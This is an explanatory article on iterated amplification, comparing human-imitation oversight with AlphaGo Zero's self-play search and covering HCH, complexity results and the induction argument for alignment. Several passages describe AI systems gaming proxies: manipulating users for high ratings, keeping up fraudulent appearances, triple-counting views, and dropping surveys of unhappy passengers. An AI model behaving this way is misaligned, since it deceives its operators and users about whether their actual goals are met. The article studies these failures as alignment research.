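# Imitation-based oversight: copying human judgement and extending it by recursive search

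## Background: imitation, reward and tree search

Imitation-based oversight is a proposed way of training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. A model learns to answer questions as one particular person, the overseer, would. The overseer then answers harder questions with copies of the model as assistants, and the model learns to reproduce the better answers that result. The best-known version is iterated amplification. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a proof of concept for the idea. The comparison is useful because Go is simple enough to show the whole mechanism, though it fails in one important respect.

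### The supervision problem

Training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing, whether a correct answer to copy or a score to raise. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where this signal can come from. The easiest case is an algorithmic signal, which a computer can generate. For example, a few lines of code can determine who won a game of noughts and crosses, and a programmer who already has a correct algorithm can run it to produce as many worked examples as training needs.

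Most useful work has no such check, so training relies on people instead. They label photographs for a model to learn from, or judge whether a car is driving well. Christiano and colleagues call this a human signal. The person need not be able to do the job unaided, since people can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced.

For some tasks, a single human can neither do the work nor understand enough of it to grade someone else's attempt. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale". Examples include setting economic policy and running the security of a large computer network. The paper works through one case at length, a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI could learn to imitate human verdicts on such designs, but those verdicts may be far from the best available. It could instead learn from how transit systems turn out in the long run,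 but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

### Copying a demonstrator, or maximising a score

Imitation learning means training a model to predict what a demonstrator does, and then letting the model act on its own predictions. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, give a simple loss for it, a loss being the quantity that training tries to make small. Write p(a|s) for the probability that the model assigns to action a in situation s, and a* for the action that the demonstrator chose. The loss on that example is

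−log p(a*|s)

The loss is zero if the model gave the demonstrator's action, a*, a probability of one, about 0.7 if it gave one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The loss does not depend on whether a* was a good action. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss over a large set of examples.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The model acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. The original AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion, was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used 30 million positions from an online Go server to train a network to predict the human player's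 move. The network was correct on 57% of positions held back from training. They then trained it further by having it play against earlier versions of itself.

The update rules for the two stages are nearly the same. In the imitation stage, each step shifts the weights to raise log p(a|s), where a is the human's move. In the reinforcement stage, a is the program's own move, and the rule multiplies the step by +1 if the program won the game and by −1 if it lost. The network trained by reinforcement beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games.

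Winning is the real aim in Go, so training a program to maximise it does no harm. Outside games, training also pushes a model towards whatever the reward function measures, but Christiano wrote in 2017 that it is not clear where to get a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about. Developers tend to use a short-term proxy that correlates with the real aim. In a 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues give the hypothetical example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and might be a decent guide to long-term benefit to society. A model that maximises it may end up maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For real cases, they cite earlier work, including a collection of anecdotes from evolutionary computation.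 These cases show that proxies can fail, but don't establish how often this happens.

An imitator has no score to raise in this way. But it inherits the demonstrator's mistakes, and by itself it has no obvious way to surpass the demonstrator, though in games tree search provides one.

### Game trees

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, and nothing depends on chance. A game tree contains every position that can arise from a given starting point, with a branch for each legal move. In principle, one can solve such a game by working backwards from the finished games, whose values are set by the rules for winning. One move before the end, the player to move will choose the result that is best for them, so that position has the same value as the result they choose. Repeating this step gives a value to every earlier position back to the start, where the best move is the one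 that leads to the highest value for the player making it.

In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) gives a small example. The first player has two possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. After move A, the replies lead to positions worth 3 and 6 to the first player, so the opponent will pick the 3. After move B, one of the replies leads to a position worth 2. The search can skip the last position, because the opponent can already hold the first player to 2 or less after B, and A guarantees 3. In the best case, this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the number of end positions a program must examine to about the square root of the total, for example from a million to about a thousand.

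Full-sized games have too many possible sequences of moves to search, even if perfect pruning reduces the number to its square root. With b legal moves per position and d moves per game, there are roughly bᵈ sequences. In the 2016 AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues put b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, which makes about 10¹²³ sequences. For Go the figures are 250 and 150, which make about 10³⁶⁰. Perfect pruning would still leave about 10⁶² sequences for chess and 10¹⁸⁰ for Go.

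Programs therefore limit the depth of the search by stopping before the end of the game and estimating the winner with a value function. They also limit its breadth by focusing on moves that a policy (a rule that gives each move a probability) rates as promising.

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, builds a small part of the tree by sampling. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down through the positions the program has already stored. It favours moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves it has hardly tried. When it reaches a position that isn't stored, the program adds that position to the tree and, in the classic version, finishes the game from there with quick, often random moves. This playout, or rollout, ends in a win or a loss, and the program records the result for every move along the path. After thousands of simulations, the program plays the move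 it has explored most.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The 2016 program learned first, then used search during play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made search part of training. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with a neural network whose weights are random. The network takes in a board position and returns a policy p, which gives a probability for each move, and a value v, which estimates whether the player to move will win. Training then repeats the following loop.

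1. From the current position the program runs 1,600 simulations. At each step down the tree it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value that the search has found below that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to p(a|s) × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move). Early on, the bonus sends the search towards moves that p favours. As visits pile up Q takes over, so the search can overrule p.
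2. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the resulting v into Q for every move on the path.
3. The visit counts at the starting position become a new set of move probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π, and does the same for the other side when its turn comes.
4. The game ends and the rules determine the winner, which the program records as z = +1 or −1 from the point of view of whoever was to move.
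5. Training adjusts the network on the stored positions so as to minimise

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a|s) + c‖θ‖²

The middle term is the imitation loss again, with the search as the demonstrator. If π put all its probability on a single move a*, the term would reduce to −log p(a*|s). The first term pulls v towards the actual results of games. The last term penalises large network weights θ, scaled by a small constant c, to curb overfitting. In the main setup, an updated network took over generating games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 trial games against the best network so far.

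Christiano describes p and v as trained by supervised learning, while DeepMind's researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning. Both descriptions fit. Each update trains p and v to make predictions, as in supervised learning, but the procedure is also reinforcement learning because the program generates its own examples using a search aimed at winning.

The loop improves play because searching with p usually finds better moves than p does alone. Copying those moves improves p, which makes the next search stronger. Silver and colleagues report that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Much of the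 program's strength therefore still came from search after training.

They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did (54% against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within the first day of training.

The 2016 AlphaGo evaluated new positions by averaging its value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list this among the differences from earlier versions and say that the program relies on its network to evaluate positions. Christiano's summary obscures this change by describing the search as MCTS plus "a rollout to see who wins". The search mostly evaluates positions using v, a learned estimate, and uses the rules to determine the result only when a simulation reaches the end of a game.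 The program plays complete games against itself, and their results affect the search indirectly, through the training of v.

### Expert iteration and the outside check

Anthony and colleagues had published nearly the same loop a few months earlier for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In their method, which they call expert iteration, a slow expert (the tree search) picks moves and a fast apprentice (the network) learns to imitate them. The apprentice then guides the next round of search, which makes the expert stronger. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes the method as a form of approximate policy iteration, which alternates between improving a policy and fitting a model to the improved version.

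The Hex experiments measure one turn of the loop in isolation. A network trained on the moves of a plain MCTS player roughly matched that player without looking ahead, winning 87 of 162 games. When the researchers used the network to guide the search, the new player beat the original MCTS player in 97% of games. The guidance halved the speed of the search, so a fair comparison is a plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of games against the original player.

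The apprentice's strength also depended on what it copied from the search. One network learned only the move that the search finally chose, while another learned how the search had spread its visits over all the moves. They predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively, but the second network was about 50 Elo points stronger. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which penalises the apprentice only slightly for confusing moves that the search found nearly equal, so the apprentice can prioritise accuracy in decisions that matter more.

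Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the AlphaGo Zero loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the program AlphaZero. They had to allow for draws, which score 0, and they simplified some of the training. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a world-champion program.

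In all of these programs, the rules of the game decide who won, however much p, v and the search agree, and the training loop depends on this. The policy copies the search and the search relies on the value function, so if v learned only from the search, a mistaken estimate of some type of position could persist indefinitely. Learning from real results helps correct such mistakes. If v overrates a position, the program steers into it and loses more often than v predicted, and the (z − v)² term pulls the estimate down. This check is coarse because it grades a whole game between two copies of the same player, not the individual moves.

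A commenter on Christiano's post observed that someone eventually wins the game, which keeps p tied to real outcomes. A reply added that this holds even for simulated games in which both sides move at random. Iterated amplification has no such external objective, and Christiano and colleagues call this its key difference from expert iteration. For example, no set of rules determines which of two transit systems is better designed.

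## How a human judgement is copied, amplified and copied again

Iterated amplification has no external reward function, so its training signal has to come from the overseer. In the amplification step, Christiano and colleagues let the overseer, H, answer each training question with the help of X, the model in training. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this combination of one person and several calls to the current model. In the distillation step, X learns to give the combination's answers quickly and without H, just as an ordinary imitator learns from a person working alone.

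The procedure relies on two human abilities, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with the job of defending a computer network. A person must be able to break any piece of the job into smaller ones, as when "defend a collection of servers and routers" is divided into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how these might interact. A person must also be able to do the smallest pieces unaided, such as judging whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

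### One question, answered with help

Suppose Q is which of two transit designs a city should build. H first asks X a subquestion, Q₁, such as which design would be more useful, and X returns an answer, A₁. H reads it and asks Q₂, such as which design would cost less in total. H might also ask about the risks of each design. After a fixed number of subquestions, k, H gives a final answer, A. Combining the subanswers takes facts and value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. Nobody has to write these judgements down as a formula. The hope is that X will learn them from the answers it copies.

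The program stores the exchange as a transcript:

τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

X supplies the subanswers A₁ to Aₖ. H supplies the k subquestions and the final answer, so one transcript records k + 1 human decisions. H sees each subanswer before choosing the next subquestion, so later subquestions can depend on earlier answers.

H divides each question into subquestions only one level deep. X answers Q₁ without asking subquestions of its own. Repeating the process adds depth, because X learned to answer questions like Q₁ from earlier occasions when H divided them up.

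### Four processes and a second model

Neural networks can need millions of examples, far more than a person could provide this way. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to predict what H would do, and H′ stands in for H in most of the work. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The program draws a question Q from a distribution D, which sets how often each question comes up. H answers Q with X's help, and the program stores the transcript.
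2. H′ learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. The program draws more questions from D, and H′ answers them with X's help. This time the program keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. X learns from these pairs to predict A from Q.

The loss for X on one pair is −log p(A|Q), the same imitation loss as before, with H′ and X together as the demonstrator. The corresponding loss for H′ on one transcript is

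−Σᵢ log p(Qᵢ | Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁) − log p(A | Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ)

This has one term for each of H's decisions and none for X's answers.

H′ has less to learn than X. In the transit example, it must learn that someone comparing designs should ask about cost, and how much the answer should count, but it needn't learn what either design costs. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect H′ to need much less data. Their experiments used a hand-written program in place of H, and each task required the program's help between 6,000 and 24,000 times.

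H keeps supplying transcripts throughout training, and H′ keeps updating on them. This is necessary because H′ has to predict how H will respond to X's answers, which change as X improves. An H′ that had only seen H respond to nonsense would have no basis for predicting what H does with good answers.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) splits the work of H′ between a Questioner, which writes the subquestions, and a Checker, which turns the subanswers into a final answer. A third module, the Answerer, corresponds to X. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, suggests letting the main model take the human's place for a fixed fraction of questions, or more often when it is confident. He calls the whole procedure imitative amplification, to distinguish it from versions in which the amplified overseer scores answers instead of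 supplying answers to copy.

At the start of training X answers at random, so H in effect works alone. X first learns the answers that H can give without help. H can then answer slightly harder questions by dividing them into easy ones that X can answer, and X learns the answers to the harder questions in turn. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes each round as a gain followed by a smaller loss, because H with X does better than X alone and the newly trained X falls a little short of the pair it copies. H stays the same person throughout, and X improves only if the gain exceeds the loss.

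X is not given the subquestions behind the answers it copies, so it can reach those answers by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally will. They consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

### Which questions to train on

X is a useful assistant only on the kinds of question it has been trained on. D therefore has to cover the questions the developers care about, the subquestions H asks to answer them, and the subquestions of those subquestions. If D contained only comparisons between transit systems, X would have no training on other questions H might ask, such as what similar projects had cost. H would then have to base the final answer partly on a guess, and X would learn to copy that answer.

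One task in the 2018 paper illustrates the choice of D. The context is a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges up to 64 items, and the question is where an item x ends up after applying the rule k times, for k from 2 to 63. To find σ¹⁰(x), H asks where x ends up after five applications, then where the resulting item ends up after five more. If k is odd, H applies the rule once more at the end.

The researchers had the program pick one of five bands at random (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) and then a k within that band. Halving k moves the question down exactly one band, so X regularly practises every subquestion that H will ask. If the program had picked k evenly from the 62 possible values, more than half of the questions would have had a k of 32 or above. Only about 3% would have had k = 2 or k = 3, even though every chain of halvings passes through one of these values.

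The halving stops at a single application, σ(x), which the paper calls a primitive question. H learns facts about the permutation by asking these questions, and the correct answers come back immediately, without going through X. X takes in the entire permutation, while H and H′ see only the few facts they ask for. A person might likewise be able to oversee questions about a hundred-page design document without reading all of it, provided that they can divide the questions without seeing the whole document. When the subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive, H can answer with a question mark instead of guessing.

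In these tasks the researchers could write down a suitable D in advance. For a realistic job, developers would start with the questions they care about and then have to work out what else H will ask. Christiano and colleagues make the system designer responsible for this, and warn that D also determines how X divides its limited capacity between kinds of question.

### A worked example: taking stones

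Readers can follow the procedure by hand using a small game. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The question is whether the player to move can force a win from a pile of n stones.

If the pile is empty, H answers "loss" for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. Otherwise H asks about piles of n − 1 and n − 2 stones, the two piles the player could leave for the opponent. H answers "win" if either is a loss for the opponent, who moves next, and "loss" otherwise. For a pile of one stone, H asks only about the empty pile.

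Suppose first that there is no model, and that H hands each subquestion to another person who follows the same rule. Let C(n) be the number of people consulted about a pile of n, including the person who receives the original question. Then C(0) = 1, C(1) = 2, and for larger piles

C(n) = 1 + C(n − 1) + C(n − 2)

For piles of 0 to 10, this gives 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 20, 33, 54, 88, 143 and 232 consultations. Nearly all of the 232 consultations for a pile of 10 are repeats, and 89 of the 232 people answer the same question about the empty pile. A pile of 30 needs more than 3.5 million consultations.

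Now suppose H has X to consult, and each round of training adds one new pile, starting with the smallest.

| Round | Pile | What X tells H | H's answer, which X learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (H needs no help) | loss |
| 2 | 1 | 0 is a loss | win |
| 3 | 2 | 1 is a win, 0 is a loss | win |
| 4 | 3 | 2 is a win, 1 is a win | loss |
| 5 | 4 | 3 is a loss, 2 is a win | win |
| 6 | 5 | 4 is a win, 3 is a loss | win |
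| 7 | 6 | 5 is a win, 4 is a win | loss |
| 8 | 7 | 6 is a loss, 5 is a win | win |
| 9 | 8 | 7 is a win, 6 is a loss | win |
| 10 | 9 | 8 is a win, 7 is a win | loss |
| 11 | 10 | 9 is a loss, 8 is a win | win |

Round 1 teaches X about pile 0 and round 11 teaches it about pile 10. H makes at most two calls to X per question, and one pass through all the rounds takes 19 calls. If every round covered all the piles, X would need fewer rounds, because one correct answer of "loss" from X is enough for H to settle a question. H would get pile 2 right in round 2, whatever X answered about pile 1, and pile 10 right by round 8.

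In the table, X learns each answer perfectly from one lesson and never forgets it. A real network would need many repetitions, and a wrong answer about one pile could affect its answers about larger piles.

The losing piles are 0, 3, 6 and 9, the multiples of three. X could store the eleven answers as a list, or it could learn a rule that checks whether n is divisible by three. With that rule it could judge a pile of 3,000 as easily as a pile of 3. Nobody needed to know the rule beforehand, since H only looked one move ahead.

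### HCH and its variants

If training continued without end and X became a perfect copy of the system it imitates, X would answer any question exactly as H would with X's help. H would in effect be consulting perfect copies of H, who could consult further copies in the same way. Christiano describes this process in *Humans consulting HCH*, on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, and calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He proposes it as his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he also calls it a "pretty problematic model".

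In symbols, HCH satisfies

HCH = Amplifyᴴ(HCH)

That makes it a fixed point, meaning that amplification leaves it unchanged. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification reaches this point only if the model predicts perfectly on every possible input, which would require infinite training data, model size and training time. In the ideal version described in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, time also stops for each person in the tree until the answers to their subquestions arrive.

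The equation doesn't guarantee an answer. If every copy of H passed its question on unchanged, none of them would ever answer. Each line of subquestions has to end in one that a person can answer alone, as the stone game does at pile 0.

Because HCH itself is out of reach, Christiano also defines versions based on algorithms that could exist:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. It is P's prediction of what the person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
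- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A. It is the output A produces when it tries to get the highest score from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
- A third version replaces the predictor with a prediction market, in which traders bet on what a person will say after consulting the market.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Humans consulting HCH* points out that even HCHᴾ is a target that training can only approach. At level 0, P learns to predict the person's own answers. Each further level needs another training process based on the level before, and HCHᴾ is the limit of infinitely many levels.

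Because max-HCHᴬ is defined recursively, it is not the same as the output that HCH would score highest. Arbital's page presents maximising HCH's score as much more likely to produce good actions, but ordinary training methods can't use that score because no one can observe it. They can use scores from a person assisted by the current model.

None of these versions can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCHᴬ can probably match its algorithm, but he finds this "much dicier" for the other two. He also sees a tension between usefulness and safety, because a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

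The copies in the basic tree share nothing except the text of their questions and answers. A copy looking into construction costs won't know what another has found out about delays unless its question includes that information. In strong HCH, copies can also message each other directly and use a shared memory, so work done in one branch can help copies in another. The basic tree is called weak HCH. Most readers take "HCH" to mean the weak version, but according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorses as a reasonable account of his views, he now uses it for the strong one.

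### The size of the tree, and PSPACE

If everyone in the tree asks b subquestions, and there are d levels below the original question, the number of consultations is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each question has ten subquestions and there are five levels of subquestions, the total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 questions. At 15 minutes each, answering them would take nearly 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Two more levels would increase that to about 1,400 years. After successful distillation, a single call to X replaces the whole tree. Christiano and colleagues describe X, if all goes well, as an approximation of "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

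Complexity theory offers a way to compare what such a tree could do with what H could do alone. It classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the question. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than P, although nobody has proved it.

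The comparison replaces H with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Copying H alone then gives a model that can solve problems in P. Irving and colleagues match amplification to a standard description of PSPACE as recursion of polynomial depth. The tree may contain exponentially many questions, but a computer can work through it one branch at a time, keeping each answer and discarding the work behind it. The memory needed therefore depends mostly on the tree's depth, although the time depends on its full size. In the stone game, the full tree for a pile of 10 has 232 consultations, but at most 11 questions are open at once, one for each pile size from 10 down to 0.

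PSPACE is a broad class of problems. Irving and colleagues' examples include playing any competitive game of polynomial length perfectly and counting an exponentially large collection of objects, provided each object is easy to check. They arrive at the same class for debate, a training game in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* shows that, with greater depth, weak HCH can solve any problem in PSPACE by simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each copy of H receives the machine's entire tape in its question, carries out one step, and passes the updated tape to the next copy. The tape stays short enough for a copy to read, but the chain of copies may be exponentially long.

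A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, makes better use of chains that long. Instead of putting the tape in the question, H asks for the machine's state and the symbol it is reading at step i. The answer follows from a few questions about step i − 1. The questions stay short because even an enormous i takes few digits to write. Weak HCH can therefore solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This doesn't contradict the PSPACE comparison, which allows only polynomial depth. Strong HCH can solve any problem that a program could decide with unlimited time and memory, because its messages can contain pointers to text stored elsewhere, which let copies work on a tape far too long for any of them to read.

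All these results assume perfect training, and Irving and colleagues describe their own only as analogies. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* based an objection on the proofs. If physical machines can't solve problems outside P, and the perfectly trained model can, then no physical machine can be that model. Safety arguments that assume perfect training would then not apply to any model that someone could build.

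Another commenter replied that complexity classes describe how the resources a problem needs grow with its size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. The commenter still thought it useful to know what a method would do at its optimum. The reply seems right about people, but a gap remains between the ideal tree and a trained model. The proofs concern which answers the overseer's method defines, given unlimited help. They don't show that a real network can learn to produce those answers, and in chess it almost certainly can't.

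### Perfect chess

An HCH tree could in principle play perfect chess by working backwards from finished games. H lists the legal moves in a position and gives each resulting position to a copy, who does the same until the game ends. H and the copies need to know the rules and how to pick the best of several results, but they don't need to be good at chess. The full tree is far too large to build, but HCH is an ideal with no limit on size.

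A trained imitator couldn't do the same. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains that distillation trains a model to predict the answers of a system that thinks for much longer. The model can match those answers only if there is a faster way to reach them. The stone game has one, since dividing by three replaces the whole search.

Nobody knows of such a shortcut for chess, and results about larger boards suggest that there isn't one. On an n × n board, without a rule that limits the length of games, chess is as hard as any problem in EXP, which rules out a polynomial-time method for perfect play. With a generalised version of the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after a long stretch without a capture or pawn move, it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. These results describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, so they don't establish how hard the ordinary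 8 × 8 game is.

Training on chess would probably start well. X could learn to recognise finished games, then positions one move from the end, then two. Eventually a network of fixed size could no longer store the correct answers or work them out in one pass, so X would have to rely on fallible judgements about which side looks better, as AlphaGo Zero's network does in Go.

### The parts beside AlphaGo Zero's

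Most parts of the AlphaGo Zero loop have a counterpart in iterated amplification.

| Part | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast guess | The policy p gives a probability for each move | X gives an answer |
| Slower, better process | Tree search with 1,600 simulations | H or H′ asks subquestions and combines X's answers |
| Training target | π, the spread of the search's visits over moves | A, the final answer |
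| Estimate where the search stops | The value v | X's answers to the subquestions |
| Version used to generate data | The best network so far, replaced after a win rate above 55% in trial games | An average of X's recent weights |
| Final result | z, which the rules determine | None |

The two searches differ most in how they are directed. AlphaGo Zero's search follows a fixed formula, while in amplification H chooses what to look into, and H′ learns to make similar choices.

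Some decompositions still look a lot like search. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, X has to find the first step on the shortest path between two points in a network. H asks X for a first step, then gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random. If both candidates are valid, H asks X about distances and keeps the closer one. H is trying to improve on X's current guess, much as tree search improves on p, rather than breaking the question into smaller parts.

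The lack of a final result also affects the choice of which version of X generates data. Trial games can't show which of two versions gives better answers, so the 2018 experiments generated data using X's weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches. Early trials suggested that averaging made training more stable, but it doesn't test whether the newer X is any better.

OpenAI describes iterated amplification as building its training signal from scratch, so the goal has to come from how H answers the simplest questions and combines simpler answers to answer the rest. In the stone game, H's verdict on pile 0 determines what counts as winning, as the rules do in Go. Suppose H called pile 0 a win for the player to move and changed nothing else. X would then learn the reverse game, in which whoever takes the last stone loses, and would judge a pile of 10 a loss instead of a win. Training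 would run just as smoothly, and X could match its targets just as closely.

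## The case that amplified imitation can supervise tasks beyond human reach

Since training would run just as smoothly toward the wrong goal, proponents have to defend the claims that every round makes X more capable and that X keeps trying to do what H wants. In a December 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano said he calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, so an aligned system can still be bad at its job.

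### The argument by induction

*Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes the goal as building assistants that can compete with the most capable unaligned systems and only try to help their operators. Such assistants wouldn't prevent wars or settle what people ought to value. They might give their operators something like the work of 1,000 competent people over ten years, much faster and at much lower cost.

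Proponents such as Christiano and Ajeya Cotra see amplification as a way to make an imitator more capable than the person it copies without giving it a score to maximise.

Christiano's plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them into more capable agents without introducing any, and repeat. Optimisation here means searching for whatever best achieves some end, and it is harmful if H would reject the end or the means. The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. If the first X is aligned, and amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, then every later X is aligned, however capable it becomes.

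The first assumption is that a weak model trained on a person's answers has no harmful aims of its own. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* offers some recent support for this, finding it increasingly unlikely that pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, would by itself produce a coherent misaligned model. The post expresses more concern about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, to which its author had earlier given a 20–25% chance of catastrophe. This favours starting with imitation, but a conclusion about ordinary pre-training doesn't establish what happens when a model learns from its own amplified answers for many rounds.

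Amplification then has to combine aligned copies into an aligned whole, which doesn't happen automatically. In the FAQ's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of copies proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, meets that subgoal by counting every view three times. Each group did what it was asked, but the result is useless to the operator.

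Christiano accepts that aligned parts can add up to a misaligned system. His reply is that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so a designer can look for ways of combining copies that avoid them. The FAQ calls this an open question and describes two lines of work on it:

- Reliability amplification combines agents that are right only some of the time, say 80%, into a group that is right almost always. The simplest version is a majority vote. If the copies made independent errors, three of them would be right about 90% of the time and nine about 98%. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.
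- Security amplification shrinks the set of inputs that make the group behave unpredictably. An example of such an input is a strange but compelling argument that leads otherwise sensible agents astray.

Distillation has to produce a faster model without introducing new aims. Proponents argue that the team should be able to recognise a subversive plan from the new X, because X is weaker than the team it copies. This assumes that the team can see enough of how X reached its answer, since a harmful plan may look fine from the outside. The FAQ lists producing understandable descriptions of a model's reasoning as a major unsolved problem.

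Imitation is also only part of Christiano's plan for this step. According to the FAQ, it mainly serves to get each new model started, and most of the assurance of alignment would come from rewarding the model for answers and explanations that the amplified overseer approves of. The procedure in the 2018 paper, where X only copies answers, is therefore simpler than the scheme Christiano expected to be safe.

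Finally, alignment has to survive many rounds. Someone who delegates a job through a hundred well-meaning assistants can expect the last one to have a distorted idea of it. The FAQ concedes this and says the induction should preserve a more cautious disposition, which Christiano calls corrigibility. A corrigible assistant questions whether it is really helping and checks with its overseer when unsure. Christiano's intuition is that this disposition is simple enough to teach and tends to reinforce itself, because a cautious agent tries to find out where it might be going wrong. If so, small errors in copying would tend to shrink over the rounds. He acknowledges that corrigibility may prove unlearnable or unstable, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

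A parallel induction applies to capability. It requires that, for every level below the best that the learning algorithm can reach, amplification can lift some weaker X past that level. If no amount of consultation could get past a certain level, training would stall there, even if every X along the way were perfectly aligned.

### Why thinking longer might preserve a person's aims

Christiano argues in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a policy "think longer" might.

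The difference lies in what happens to a flawed goal as the system gets stronger. Suppose a program plans a transit system by searching for the design with the highest predicted passenger satisfaction. A short search might suggest running buses more often. A much longer one might find that the easiest way to raise the score is to stop surveying passengers on the worst routes. The longer search worked as intended, because it raised the score, but nothing in the procedure could lead the program to check whether the score was a good measure.

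A person who spends longer on the same problem can reconsider the goal as well as the plan. They might notice that the survey leaves people out, or ask what the satisfaction figure was supposed to measure. More thinking might likewise make a policy both more capable and better aligned, provided it meets Christiano's condition that it start out close enough to being aligned that it in some sense "wants" to be aligned. If the policy started with a different aim, more thinking would presumably make it better at pursuing that aim.

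The contrast with MCTS is only partial, because a person can use assistants to run a search. H could ask X for 1,000 transit plans and choose the one that looks best. Christiano told Filan that search is trivially easy to divide up this way if a person can recognise a good answer. But H's impression of each plan then serves as the score, and a large enough search may find plans that look good only because of flaws in H's judgement. So amplification preserves aims only if H uses the copies mostly to understand the options, or is careful about how hard to search among options that H can't fully judge, and the procedure doesn't enforce either condition.

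### Copies need only help at all

Amplification also has to make X more capable, and proponents think this requirement is easy to meet. Christiano illustrated this in 2016 with a question-answering system that had the relevant facts but hadn't combined them, so it couldn't say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Someone could still work out the answer by asking the system how people measure solubility, and then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. The answers were 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is about six times as soluble.

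The same approach applies to the transit designs. Christiano and colleagues divide the question of total cost into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs. To estimate construction costs, one copy of X could find comparable projects, and another could work out how the new project differs from them. A final copy that reads these findings should give a better answer than one that has to make a snap judgement.

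They compare this to organising a team of people, and argue that a team of copies is easier to manage in three ways.

The team doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still a useful target for training. The ten copies are needed only temporarily, because the next X learns to give the improved answers alone.

The copies also don't have to work at the same time. Many jobs are hard to split between people working in parallel because each stage depends on the one before, but a copy of X can wait until the previous copy has finished.

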